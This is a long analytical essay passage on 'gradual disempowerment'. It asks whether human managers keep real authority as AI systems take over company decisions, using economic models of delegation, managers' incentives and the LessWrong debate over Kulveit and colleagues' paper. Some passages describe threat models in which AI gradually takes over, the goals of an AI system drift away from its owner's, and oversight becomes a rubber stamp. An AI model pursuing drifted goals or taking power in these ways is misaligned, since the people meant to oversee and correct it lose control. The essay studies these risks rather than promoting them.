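The argument from competition assumes that companies run by AI do better than companies where people still make the decisions. When Kulveit and colleagues' paper was debated on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one defender of its thesis simplified this to a contest between two teams of people and AI systems. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B gives its AI the same instruction but requires that the team's people stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives the week, Team A should win, but its people would no longer be in power.

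A critic asked why only one team should survive, and whether B's condition would set it back every week or only once. This matters because repeated setbacks compound. If one of two equally large companies gives up 10% of its size once to keep people in charge, and both then grow at the same rate, it will always have 47% of their combined size. If keeping people in charge instead means that it grows by 5% a year while the other grows by 10%, its share falls to 28% after twenty years and 9% after fifty.

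A company that keeps surplus staff for a manager's status pays their wages every year, but this doesn't always slow its growth. It might pay them out of money that it would otherwise have given to shareholders, as in Williamson's model, and still invest as much as its rivals. A manager who insists on approving every decision may be a bigger handicap than one who keeps too many clerks, because the resulting delays are harder to offset by paying shareholders less.

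AI might also be able to run a company some years before it can do so better than good human managers. *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history of automated business, allows for such a period. Its first companies without human workers appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks, and many slow adopters stay in business until the middle or late 2030s, when they can no longer compete on price. The dates are invented and could be far too late, but the order is plausible. While AI-run companies perform worse, competition favors companies that keep human managers.

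Owners must also believe that automation pays before they order it, and they can overestimate or underestimate its benefits. Senior management at the telecoms company that Pachidi and colleagues studied dismissed the account managers because it believed a false report of the algorithms' success. The finance head's report about unusual invoices could instead lead her owner to underestimate automation and keep her department. Competition depends less on what people believe. If the automated company can charge less, customers will buy from it without knowing how it approves invoices.

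Laws that require human managers could stop owners from replacing them with AI, but such laws may be easy to evade and hard to maintain under competition. In *Looking back from 2041*, nearly every country still requires company directors to be human and several require human officers, but the people in these posts increasingly let AI do much or all of their work. Mowshowitz expects rules on human oversight to have the same weakness, because many people will agree to act as a front for an AI system. He adds that competition from other countries would put extreme pressure on such rules. In one version of Critch's story, countries with looser rules attract the automated firms and boom, while stricter countries either relax their rules or lose importance.

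Competitive pressure should be strongest where goods cross borders easily. A foreign company can undercut a manufacturer whose government requires human managers, but it can't easily undercut a hospital or a notary. A legal requirement could therefore keep people making decisions in some local services long after exporters had handed theirs to AI, as long as the law required a person to make the decision and not just sign it.

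### What the owners keep

Many critics on LessWrong accept that managers will lose but ask whether humanity will lose too. The AI researcher Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people could stop earning wages and still receive the economy's income, because they own the capital. Competition doesn't require anyone to give AI systems property, since an owner can compete well by letting his systems make as much money for him as possible, without any oversight.

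A similar reply to Critch is that a firm loyal to its shareholders would automate as fully and trade as fast as any other, so competition alone doesn't explain why its profits would stop benefiting shareholders.

Davidson expects power to become much more concentrated, since few people own much capital. But he doubts that the few at the top would lose control. Dozens of people run the leading AI companies and the governments that matter most, and if their AI advisers are truthful, these leaders will hear about the danger in time to make a deal. He guesses that a scenario in which the technical problem of alignment is solved but all humans still lose power is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

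Davidson also questions whether handover is bad. He thinks that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to AI that reliably served human interests could be a grave mistake. If he is right, a finance head who blocks a trustworthy system is doing harm. Her resistance is easier to justify while nobody can tell whether the system is trustworthy. Davidson expects people to understand gradual disempowerment better once it is under way, and delay would give them more time to respond.

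Kulveit answered that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs for the Crown in about the thirteenth century, when the king had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in them. Kulveit expects institutions to train their AI systems to serve the institution, while the people nominally in charge merely approve what the systems propose. A government could avoid this by training its systems to obey the president personally, but that would amount to a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects the state and its citizens to fight. He also notes that people who live on capital depend on the state to enforce their property rights.

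One of his co-authors added that leaders may knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a century of wealth and power before their AI takes over. Each leader who accepts puts pressure on the others, because they need power now to have any later. Leaders who try to cooperate still have to agree on how to divide the gains, and no division is obviously correct.

Davidson was not persuaded and asked why the people in charge wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals. Another commenter objected to the royal example because English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The history of the corporation may be a better precedent for Kulveit's point. When Berle and Means asked in 1932 whom corporate managers served, shareholders had already lost much of their control to salaried managers without being overthrown.

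An owner who replaces his managers with AI is in the same position as the finance head in Aghion and Tirole's model, with real authority over only the few decisions he has time to examine. This does him little harm if the system pursues his goals, which is why Davidson's case depends so heavily on alignment. But the system's goals could drift from his and do him serious harm, and he will have dismissed the people most likely to notice the drift.

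## The view that managers keep their posts while AI takes the decisions

Owners and managers may not have to fight over AI, because they can want different things from the same department. The owner of the finance head's company wants to save $2.5 million a year and get sound decisions about invoices and credit, while the head wants to keep her rank. All of the saving comes from cutting thirty jobs below her, so he can still leave her the title, the salary grade and the right to sign. If he cares more about speed than wages, he might even let her keep all forty staff, as long as they don't slow the system down.

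On this view, status incentives could keep managers employed without slowing the handover of decisions to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might look in politics. Politicians would still formally make the decisions, but they would consult AI systems on which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is.

Companies have a reason to offer managers this bargain. Narayandas and Zhang recommend giving managers the right to override the system. The Harvard Business School AI Institute explains that this right isn't enough by itself, because a manager who watches the system do the core of her job would still feel that her expertise is useless. She also needs a new job description built around higher-order judgment. Together, the right to override and the new job description remove her reason to resist, whether or not she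 ends up deciding anything.

### Eighty decisions a week

In Aghion and Tirole's model, authority can move while titles stay the same. If the superior is informed with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the subordinate's share of decisions is (1 − *E*)*e*. If the subordinate is an AI system with *e* = 0.95, its share is 0.95(1 − *E*).

Suppose the finance head sets aside 20 hours a week for approvals and needs 15 minutes to look into a proposal properly, so she can look into 80 a week. If the system sends her 100 proposals a week, *E* is 0.8. If the company then gives the system more work and it sends her 400, *E* falls to 0.2.

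| | 100 proposals a week | 400 proposals a week |
|---|---|---|
| Head decides | 80 | 80 |
| System in effect decides | 19 | 304 |
| Neither knows enough | 1 | 16 |
| System's share | 0.19 | 0.76 |

Nobody's title has changed. The head works as hard and decides as many cases as before, so she could sincerely say that she is as much in charge as ever.

She signs the other proposals because she expects them to serve her fairly well. Aghion and Tirole measure this with a congruence parameter, α, which is the fraction of her best possible payoff, *B*, that she can expect from the subordinate's favorite project. If she stays uninformed, she can expect α*eB*. If she informs herself, she gets *B*. She therefore keeps looking into proposals until

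(1 − α*e*)*B* = the cost to her of a little more looking.

The left side shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed or its aims move closer to hers. Suppose α is 0.8 and the burden of looking a little more is *B* × *E*, so that *E* = 1 − α*e*. With a human clerk who has the facts half the time, the head chooses an *E* of 0.6 and the clerk in effect makes 20% of the decisions. With the AI system, which has the facts 95% of the time, she chooses 0.24 and the system makes 72%. This happens even if she is neither lazy nor overworked, because she gains less from checking a good system.

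A wider span of control lowers *E* further, because the superior divides her attention among more subordinates. In the simplest version of the model, doubling their number halves her chance of being informed about any one of them. Rob Levin, a senior partner at McKinsey, told Fortune (2025) that at one client two or three people could manage about 50 to 100 AI agents, or roughly 17 to 50 each. Agents don't need career advice or help settling disputes with colleagues, so fifty agents are easier to manage than fifty people, but each still produces work that someone has to check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls it crucial to establish how many agents a person can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors.

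Time pressure has a similar effect. In Aghion and Tirole's account of urgent decisions, the superior can start investigating only once the proposal arrives, and she loses profit while she investigates. The sooner the opportunity expires, the less she investigates. If she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves without checking. For example, if a supplier's own AI system offers a discount that expires in ten minutes, the finance head can't complete her usual fifteen-minute review in time.

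### What the signature is still worth

These shares count every decision equally, but the head can focus on the important ones. Aghion and Tirole sketch a superior who builds a reputation for intervening only in important matters. If the 80 largest of the 400 invoices account for 90% of the money, a head who looks into only those 80 still controls most of the spending.

But someone has to pick out the important cases, and companies are likely to give that job to AI as well. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, lists sorting incoming cases and summarizing long material among the main attractions of AI for managers. A good summary might let the head review a case in three minutes, which would raise her *E*, but she would know only what the summary included. Park argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still give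 final approval.

The head can also withhold her signature until she sees proof. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which one of the possible projects would lose the superior money. Even if she knows nothing about the projects, she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate shows her that his proposal isn't that project. This works only with facts she can verify at once, such as a matching purchase order, and not with a forecast that a customer will repay a loan.

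A subordinate might not want his manager to know more. In the model, he gains from making her better informed only if her favorite project would give him a share of his own payoff greater than *e*. At *e* = 0.95, his aims and hers would have to match almost perfectly. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) was an early attempt to apply this reasoning to AI systems that act strategically, whose willingness to share information could depend on what they believe the human already knows. The reasoning doesn't apply to an invoice system with no aims of its own.

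Managers were rubber-stamping decisions long before AI. Aghion and Tirole describe companies where shareholders have little control over the board, top executives may dominate it, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. Real authority in such a company passes down the hierarchy to someone who knows the facts. A finance head who signs without reading, for example, has in effect left the decision to one of her clerks. If an AI system replaces the clerk and she still signs without reading, no employee makes the decision.

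Some of the authority may go to the system's vendor. Park calls this "stacked delegation", because the company hands its judgment to a system whose limits the vendor has already set in training. He gave several AI models twenty business decisions with two options each, then changed the circumstances to favor the option the model had not recommended. Meta's Llama model became much less able to switch its recommendation after alignment training, in which a vendor tunes a model toward values such as safety and honesty. The finance head can override the system on a single invoice, but she can't change the limits on what it can recommend, and the vendor's engineers who set those limits never see her invoices.

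Owners sometimes have their own reason to leave decisions with people. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) cites a model in which a company withholds authority from an AI system that performs better than its staff, because employees who expect the system to decide have less reason to develop their own judgment. People would then keep real authority even if status played no part, but only as long as the company still had a use for their judgment.

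### Approval for the sake of appearance

A company may want to keep an approval step even if the approver contributes nothing to the decision. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) explained in *Institutionalized Organizations* why organizations have so many offices and procedures that their members ignore in daily work. Laws, professions and public opinion define what a proper organization looks like. An organization that fits the definition gains legitimacy, which brings it funding and trust and protects it from charges of negligence.

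The rules that give an organization legitimacy often interfere with its work. Organizations therefore tend to keep their formal structure as it is while doing the work as practical needs require, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Close inspection would expose the gap between the structure and the work, so managers keep inspection light or turn it into a ceremony. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees usually cooperate by accepting credentials and vague goals without examining them.

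The finance head's signature fits this description well. It assures auditors and lenders that a person is responsible for each payment, which is valuable to the company even if she never reads what she signs. Without the signature, they would trust the company less. Reviewing all 400 proposals properly would take her a hundred hours a week. If the system decides and she signs, the company keeps their trust without needing her to do those reviews.

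The company also needs someone to answer for mistakes. Matthew Kropp, who worked with Wiles on the survey of AI agents on organizational charts, told Fortune (2026) that nobody can hire, fire or review an AI system, so "some human person has to be responsible". *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) warns that this person may take the blame for outcomes she could not meaningfully control. Her approval means something only if she can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks and, in practice, override the recommendation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that reviewers need competence and time.

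Wiles and colleagues draw on Meyer and Rowan to argue that putting an "AI employee" on the organizational chart makes it seem like a legitimate member of staff. They expect the human approver, who keeps the formal authority, to rely on its work more and check it less, and they tested this in an experiment.

Ceremony should matter most where results are hard to judge. A carmaker depends more on making good cars than a school does on teaching well, because customers can inspect a car. Meyer and Rowan put schools, research units and government bureaucracies near the ceremonial end of the range. If they are right, managers whose approval is a formality will keep their posts longest where outsiders can't easily tell whether the managers still decide. Some of the finance department's results are easy to judge and others are hard. A supplier soon notices an unpaid invoice, but a customer refused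 credit may never learn whether the refusal was a mistake.

Meyer and Rowan don't regard any of this as fraud. They think people who believe in a formal structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things work out. A manager who takes her signature seriously might phone a supplier about an odd invoice, which she couldn't do if the company had abolished her post.

Decoupling can also hide that people are still in charge. Meyer and Rowan observed that expensive technology brings prestige to hospitals and businesses even if it does little for their output. A company can buy AI to look modern while its staff carry on as before. *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success* (Enriquez, 2026) describes managers under pressure to pretend that the technology works, much as the telecoms account managers did. Neither a human signature nor an AI agent on the organizational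 chart proves who makes the decisions.

### Rank from machines

Managers' desire for status could speed up the handover if they come to gain rank from AI agents and computing budgets as they now do from people. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly uses the phrase "empire of headcount" for the practice of judging managers by how many people they lead, which gives the head of 500 people far more standing than the head of five. The article calls this measure obsolete in companies that run on AI agents, where spending on labor shrinks and computing becomes a separate cost.

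The manager described earlier kept a worker because replacing that person would have left her $2,200 a year worse off. If ten AI agents could take over the job and each added a little to her standing, she would replace the worker once that added standing was worth more than $2,200 a year to her, or $220 per agent. Her bonus would be the same and she would still like having a large staff, but she would now count the agents as part of it.

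If a company ranked its departments by budget, the finance head would instead be tempted to spend whatever the AI system saved. Her forty staff cost $4 million a year. After the cut, ten staff and the AI system cost $1.5 million, so she would fall in the ranking unless she got another $2.5 million to spend, perhaps on more computing. If she got it, the owner would save nothing. She would be overspending as Williamson's manager does, but the extra money would not keep the thirty staff who were cut employed.

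The AI vendor Hebbia warns of something similar in an essay on badly managed AI agents. It calls wasted tokens, the units of text in which AI companies usually measure use, "the new headcount bloat", and uses "empire building" to describe systems that consume many tokens without making progress.

However, the number of agents a manager has may be a poor sign of rank. Fortune (2026) quotes Sivulka as saying that companies have given every employee "effectively unlimited headcount and budget". If a junior clerk can start 500 agents, having 500 will not impress anyone. A large computing budget would be a better sign, as long as such budgets are scarce and need senior approval. Machines might also fail to satisfy the desire Wentworth describes, to have other people yield. They would still add to a manager's status in Magee and Galinsky's broader sense if they impressed the manager's colleagues.

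Managers seem to like AI that acts in their name. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) explored speculative futures in which "clone agents", AI stand-ins for managers, deal with staff on their behalf. Managers largely embraced the idea as an extension of their authority and capacity, while workers worried about losing access to the real manager and having their contributions go unnoticed. A finance head who objects to a system that takes over her approvals might welcome a copy of herself that handles them, even though a machine approves the invoices in both cases.

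AI subordinates also appeal to an insecure manager because they can't compete for her job. A capable deputy might want to replace her, and her superiors might prefer him. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to appeal to rulers wary of powerful officials for the same reason. A manager who fears her deputy has a reason to automate his work first, even if automating other work would save the company more. She would then lose the person best able to tell her when the system was wrong.

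This safety may not last. The AI system isn't a candidate for her post, but the company can abolish the post or give her department to another manager who already runs his own department with the same system. By dismissing a rival, she may also have shown the chief executive that the department has little need for a human expert.

### Whom a retained manager serves

All these arrangements keep managers in their posts, at least for a time, but the worry about gradual disempowerment is wider because most people are not managers. A manager who stays for the prestige doesn't have to represent her former staff or the customers the system refuses credit. She might use whatever real authority she has to override a recommendation to cut her own budget, then approve one that harms small suppliers.

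An institution that keeps only a few managers also depends on the public much less than one with a large workforce. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government can't do too much harm to the part of the population that supplies its soldiers and police, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. A company that depends on a dozen executives only has to keep those executives content.

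Even self-interested people can refuse, leak, delay or object, however. Aghion and Tirole mention employees ordered to do things they find offensive, such as covering up a scandal or polluting a river. Some would refuse out of conscience and others for fear of prison, but either motive would help protect the river.

The more people know what is going on, the more protection this gives. Suppose each person who learns of a crooked payment has an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one of them does is 87% if forty people know, 40% if ten know, and 5% if only the head knows. By this reasoning, a manager who keeps a large staff purely for show might protect the public by accident, because every idle clerk who sees the payments is a possible witness. If the system handles the payments and only four of the forty staff ever look at them, the chance of exposure falls to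 19%.

Each form of resistance also depends on something that AI can weaken. Refusing to work does the company little harm once the system can do the job. Refusing to sign a payment stops it only if nobody else will sign it, and delay helps mainly if someone else uses the time to intervene. Leaking requires no authority, but the leaker has to understand what the system did and find somebody outside who cares.

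Personal responsibility can lead the head of an organization either to check an AI's proposals or to hide its mistakes. A head who could go to prison for a fraudulent payment has a selfish reason to check before she signs. But if she approves 304 proposals a week without checking them, after a year she will have signed almost 16,000 decisions she can't vouch for. If she later finds out that the system made serious mistakes, revealing them would also reveal her own failure to check, so she would have more to lose by speaking up than a clerk who never signed anything.

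## How much managers will give up to keep staff

An owner who wants a manager's consent has to offer her something worth more to her than her staff. The earlier examples used $3,000 a year as an illustrative value of a subordinate, *v*. A real manager's *v* has two parts. One is money, since her employer may pay more to people who run larger units, or promote them. The other is what she would still give up for staff if they didn't affect her pay or prospects. A company can remove the first part by changing its rules, but not the second, which depends on what she enjoys.

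### Points for subordinates

Some employers score each job and set its pay by the total. If a manager's job earns points for having subordinates, the manager has a reason to keep them. In Graduate School USA's *The General Schedule Supervisory Guide in Federal Agencies*, a course for US government employees, the instructor explains that the current guide, unlike the previous one, does not base a supervisor's grade on how many people they supervise.

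The current rules are in the *General Schedule Supervisory Guide* (1998) from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. The guide awards points on six factors, including the scope of the program and the difficulty of the work, and converts the total into a grade between GS-5 and GS-15. The Department of Defense's *DoD Supplement to the GSSG* (2025) lists the same six factors. The difficulty score depends on the highest grade of work that makes up at least 25% of the unit's workload. OPM specifies that the 25% refers to workload, "not positions or employees".

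This rule can reward a supervisor for losing staff. Imagine a federal payments office in which 32 clerks do GS-7 work and eight accountants do GS-11 work. The accountants put in 20% of the hours, so the head of the office gets credit for directing GS-7 work, which earns 505 points. If software takes over the work of 30 clerks, eight of the ten people left are accountants, and the head gets 800 points for directing GS-11 work. Her score for coordinating that work could also rise from 575 points to 1,120, for a total gain of 840 points. The higher grades are each 400 to 450 points wide, so her post could move up two grades after she loses three-quarters of her staff.

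She would have the opposite incentive if software took over the harder work. Suppose twelve of the forty were accountants and the software replaced six of them. The accountants' share of the hours would fall from 30% to 18%, and she could lose the same 840 points. Directing other supervisors can also earn points, which gives her a reason to protect her team leaders. The guide covers her only if she spends at least a quarter of her time supervising people, so she can't lose all her staff and stay covered. But OPM doesn't penalize automation as such, and at one of the higher levels it lists recommendations on labor-saving devices among the work that earns credit.

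### What a bigger team pays

Companies may reward large teams even if they have no rule to do so. In *Testing Models of Hierarchy*, Smeets and Warzynski (2006) studied the 1997–2004 personnel records of a large European high-tech manufacturer. The records show who reported to whom, which is rare in such data. Smeets and Warzynski compared managers of the same rank, allowing for age, education, sex and years with the company.

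Up to 2001 the average manager had a team of 28, and one with a team twice that size earned 2.8% more. Among middle managers, who direct workers through other managers, those with twice the average number of workers earned 4.1% more. Both figures were lower after 2001, at 1.9% and 3.2%. In those years, managers with larger teams received smaller bonuses. Rank made far more difference to pay than team size, since a middle manager earned about 27% more than a manager.

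A large team also improved a manager's chances of becoming a middle manager. In an average month, 0.24% of managers moved up to that rank, and having a team twice the average size raised a manager's monthly chance by about 0.07 percentage points.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of the money part of *v*. A manager on $150,000 would earn 2.8% more with 28 more people, which is $4,200 a year, or $150 per person. Her chance of promotion would also be 0.84 percentage points higher each year. If promotion means 27% more pay for ten years, that higher chance is worth about $3,400 in expected pay for each year with the larger team, or $120 per person. The total is about $270 a year for each extra subordinate.

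At that price, thirty subordinates are worth about $8,100 a year to the finance head. If the owner gave her 1% of the $2.5 million the AI system saves, she would get $25,000. For *v* to be $3,000, she would have to value each subordinate at more than $2,700 for reasons other than pay and promotion.

Even $270 may be too high, because larger teams might not cause higher pay. Smeets and Warzynski describe a 1982 theory by the economist Sherwin Rosen, in which a manager's decisions affect the productivity of everyone below her. A decision that makes each worker 1% more productive is worth ten times as much in a team of fifty as in a team of five, so companies give the largest teams to their most capable managers and pay those managers more. Acquiring more staff would not make a manager more capable, so it might not raise her pay.

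The manufacturer's records fit Rosen's theory fairly well. Managers who had led large teams before a promotion tended to have more people under them afterward, as they would if the company was learning who could handle a large team. *Performance, Career Dynamics, and Span of Control* (Smeets, Waldman and Warzynski, 2019) also found support for this combination of ability and learning. Smeets and Warzynski, whose study was published as *Too many theories, too few facts?* (2008), point out that a formal salary system could also produce the link between team size and pay.

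If Rosen is right, the finance head's ability is worth less to her company when she manages ten people instead of forty, even though she is just as able. But if the company thinks her decisions also shape the AI system's work, it could keep paying her as the head of a large operation.

### Executives with less to fear

None of these explanations requires managers to enjoy having staff. Watching managers when they are freer to please themselves is a better way to learn what they enjoy. Top executives often lose their jobs after a hostile takeover, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty American states passed laws that made such takeovers harder. The buyer had to wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets, unless the company's board had agreed in advance.

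*Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) used these laws to study what executives do once the threat of takeover recedes. Each law applied to companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. Two plants in New York could therefore face the same local economy but different takeover rules if one belonged to a company incorporated in Delaware, which passed its law in 1988, and the other to a company incorporated in California, which had no such law. The paper compared such plants using data from 1976 to 1995, and had separate, sparser data on head offices and other support offices.

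| Outcome | Change after a law |
|---|---|
| Pay of production workers | Up about 1% |
| Pay in support offices | Up about 4% |
| Number of staff in support offices | Up about 9% to 12% |
| Yearly chance that a plant closes | Down about 2 percentage points, from about 9% |
| Yearly rate of new plants | Down about 2 percentage points, from nearly 7% |
| Size of the company | No clear change |
| Return on capital | Down about 0.8 percentage points |

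These executives opened fewer plants and also closed fewer, whereas empire builders would have opened or bought more. Bertrand and Mullainathan therefore concluded that the average manager prefers a quiet life. Closing a plant means confronting unions and laying people off, and opening one means finding a good project and perhaps learning a new industry. Managers may also pay higher wages to avoid conflict with workers.

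The growth in office staff is an exception, "the only form of active empire building" that Bertrand and Mullainathan found. It matters here because the finance head's clerks do office work. But the estimate is imprecise. The office data cover only four years and don't give the offices' locations, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 22%. When they allowed for the company's sales, the estimate fell to 9% and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

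We can use Williamson's model to estimate roughly how much executives value staff from this growth. If a company has 10% more office staff and pays them 4% more, its office payroll is about 14% larger. In the earlier example, an executive who valued a dollar of staff spending the same as 20 cents of discretionary investment overspent by 56%. If she valued it at about 6 cents, she would overspend by 14%, and profit would fall by only half a percent.

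That preference is far too weak to save a job that AI can do for a fifth of the cost. The executive would give up $80,000 of discretionary funds to keep a $100,000 worker whom a $20,000 system could replace, but she values keeping the worker at only $6,000. The calculation probably understates her preference because it assumes that she had no surplus staff before the law, but the preference would have to be about thirteen times as strong to change the result.

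A department head gets little or none of the $80,000, so even a slight fondness for the worker can be reason enough to keep them. The same preference for keeping staff should therefore slow AI adoption much more in companies where department heads make the decision than in those where the chief executive does.

Karpoff and Wittry (2013), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, criticize studies that rely on these laws. Earlier laws in 38 states gave managers strong protection until a Supreme Court decision in 1982, so many companies that researchers treat as exposed to takeover before the later laws were well protected for nearly half that time. Some companies had also lobbied for the laws that covered them. Karpoff and Wittry reran the basic tests from eight studies, covering seven outcomes such as overhead costs and return on assets. Once they allowed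 for these complications, the laws' effect on four of the seven was no longer statistically significant. The seven did not include wages, plant closures or the number of office staff, so Bertrand and Mullainathan's main results may survive, but they deserve less confidence than their precision suggests.

Evidence that doesn't depend on takeover laws also suggests that executives favor the people around them. According to *Do Entrenched Managers Pay Their Workers More?*, chief executives with more control over their companies pay higher wages, especially to staff who are close to them in the hierarchy or work near headquarters. Chief executives with a larger claim on the company's cash flow do this less. They have more of their own money at stake, as the finance head would if the owner raised β, the finance head's share of the savings.

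### Waiting for people to leave

A manager who wants a quiet life may delay automation as long as one who wants a large staff, since both would rather not dismiss thirty people. But when a clerk retired, the manager who wants a large staff would fight to fill the vacancy, while the one who wants quiet could let the job lapse without upsetting anyone. If a department of forty lost 10% of its remaining staff each year and replaced nobody, it would shrink to ten in about thirteen years. At 20% a year, it would take about six.

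AI could also make her life quieter by taking over decisions she dislikes, such as refusing credit to an old customer. She might be happiest keeping all forty staff and letting the system decide. Her preference for quiet could then delay layoffs for years while speeding up the handover of decisions to AI.

Companies' overhead costs are another sign that managers avoid cuts. These costs, which include office salaries, tend to rise more when business grows than they fall when it shrinks, a pattern accountants call cost stickiness. For example, overhead might rise by 6% when sales rise by 10%, but fall by only 4% when sales fall by 10%. In *The Agency Problem, Corporate Governance, and the Asymmetrical Behavior of … Costs*, Chen, Lu and Sougiannis (2012) studied American companies in the S&P 1500 index from 1996 to 2005. They found that costs were stickier where managers had stronger incentives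 to build empires.

Sticky costs can also result from good management. A company that expects its sales to recover may keep its clerks through a bad year because dismissing them and training new ones would cost more. That reason disappears if AI can permanently do the clerks' work, since the company won't need them when sales recover. Overhead that stayed high long after a company installed a working AI system would therefore be better evidence of empire building than overhead that stays high in a recession. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because overhead also includes costs such as advertising.

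### Managers who hoard good workers

Managers take steps to keep particular people. Haegele (2022), in *Talent Hoarding in Organizations*, studied more than 30,000 office workers and managers in the German part of a large manufacturing company. Three-quarters of the managers who answered her survey reported hoarding talent, or discouraging good subordinates from moving to other departments. One method was to rate a worker's performance highly in private but give a lower rating on the measure that other departments could see.

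In a separate survey, 41% of workers said they were afraid to apply for other jobs in the company in case their manager found out. When a manager was about to move to another team, and so no longer gained by keeping people, applications from her subordinates rose by 78%. Of the additional applicants, 49% would get a new position, compared with 28% of applicants in general, so the company had been losing good candidates because managers wanted to keep them.

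These managers were mainly protecting their team's results, which affected their own pay. For department heads and those above them, bonuses made up a quarter of total pay. In Haegele's model, the amount by which a manager reduces a worker's chance of leaving is

(worker's productivity − expected productivity of a replacement) ÷ cost of hoarding to the manager.

A manager who hoards workers may feel guilty or risk a bad reputation. If a worker produces 120 units and a typical new hire produces 100, the manager hoards in proportion to the gap of 20. If an AI system could fill the vacancy and produce 115, the gap would shrink to 5 and hoarding would fall by three-quarters. If the system produced 120, the manager would have no reason to hoard. Haegele's survey fits this reasoning, since 68% of managers said they would support their workers' careers more if it were easier to replace those who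 left.

Talent hoarding is therefore weak evidence that managers will resist AI, and some hoarders might welcome it. A manager who wants subordinates for status would object to a machine no matter how productive it was. But Haegele's study shows how much managers can influence staffing by choosing what to report. A manager who can hide a good worker from other departments can probably also hide how much of her department's work a machine could do.

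### The price of control

Managers may care more about making decisions than about having staff. Economists distinguish the instrumental value of a decision right, which is what a person earns by using it, from its intrinsic value, which is what she would pay beyond that to keep it. If a manager expects $100 from making a decision herself and $110 from delegating it, she gives up $10 for control by keeping it.

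In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2012) ran a laboratory game in which people could keep authority or delegate it. They often kept it even when they would have earned more by delegating. In a lecture on the experiment, Fehr (2010) reported that more loss-averse people were more reluctant to delegate. This suggests that managers will fight harder to keep control of a decision than to gain it. A finance head hired after an AI system took over credit decisions might hardly miss them, in which case resistance would weaken as managers who remember the old arrangement retire.

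Many people without authority in the game put in less effort than would have earned them the most, and Fehr mentions a substantial minority who put in none. Staff who stay on after an AI system takes over their decisions might similarly stop checking its work, even if they have a financial reason to check.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a method for separating the value people place on decision rights themselves from what they can earn by using them. They found that a large majority of participants valued the rights themselves, and suggest that this may explain why managers value power and why organizations find it so hard to move decisions from one person to another.

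But people may value control because they want to rely on themselves, rather than because they want power over others. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) reports experiments in France and Japan that tried to separate the desires for power, independence from others, and self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control, and self-reliance was the only motive the experimenters could detect with statistical confidence.

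A manager who values self-reliance could let the system do her clerks' work and still insist on deciding who gets credit, which is nearly the reverse of what Williamson's manager would want. It is uncertain how far the experiments apply to managers, because laboratory games are short and involve modest sums. Participants also gave up control to another person, and a manager might find it easier or harder to defer to a machine.

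### Pricing the motive for AI

The evidence suggests that managers have a fairly weak preference for keeping staff and perhaps a stronger one for keeping control. A small share of the savings would outweigh what a subordinate adds to a manager's pay and prospects. It is much less clear how much a department head values having staff for its own sake, since the evidence from takeover laws is mainly about top executives. Neither Reich and colleagues' survey nor Narayandas and Zhang's theory measures this.

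A company could measure the motive by adapting Haegele's comparison of managers who are about to move with those who are staying. It could offer the same AI system to a hundred similar departments and record when each head approved job cuts. A head who knows she will soon run a different department gains little from the size of her current one. If heads approved more cuts once they knew they were leaving, attachment to their staff had probably been holding them back. Fewer approvals would more likely mean that they were leaving an unpleasant task to their successors.

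The company could measure how much heads value keeping staff by offering randomly chosen heads different shares of the savings from job cuts. If each cut saved $80,000 a year and half the heads offered 1% agreed to the cuts, the typical head would value a subordinate at about $800 a year. The company could then make the same offers to other heads, with a guarantee that a smaller staff would not affect their pay grade or promotion. If half of those offered 0.6% agreed, the typical head would value a subordinate at $480 a year for reasons other than her career.

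The company would also need to offer some heads a bonus for letting the system approve credit while all their staff stayed, to measure how much they value the decisions separately from the jobs. If heads accepted job cuts for a small bonus but demanded a large one to give up the decisions, owners could cut most of the staff cheaply but would have to pay much more to hand credit approval to the system.

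## Whether managers managed to block earlier technologies

A manager who values her staff or her decisions can protect them only if she has a say over the technology that threatens them. Managers first faced this problem on a large scale when offices bought computers. In 1958 the American business scholars Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted that by the 1980s computers would take over most of the routine decisions and communications handled by middle managers, and that organizations would need far fewer middle managers.

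### The hourglass forecast

*The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* (Pinsonneault and Kraemer, 1993) explains the view that middle managers mostly carried information between the top of an organization and the people who ran its daily operations. If a computer carried the information, executives could bypass them. Most of the managers who kept their jobs would move down into more routine work and a few would rise, leaving an organization shaped like an hourglass.

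Pinsonneault and Kraemer reviewed sixteen empirical studies, published between 1960 and 1988, of how computers affected the number of middle managers. Seven pointed to fewer middle managers and nine to more. In 19 insurance companies, computers reduced the number of management levels. At a shoe manufacturer, new merchandising and production-planning systems cut clerical staff by 17%, but managerial staff grew by more than 22%.

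One explanation for the growth is that computers produced more information, which somebody had to interpret. Managers who spent less time on routine reports could also take on decisions they had neglected or that their superiors used to make. Pinsonneault and Kraemer thought the evidence for growth was somewhat stronger, but they hesitated to draw a conclusion because few of the studies clearly defined "middle manager".

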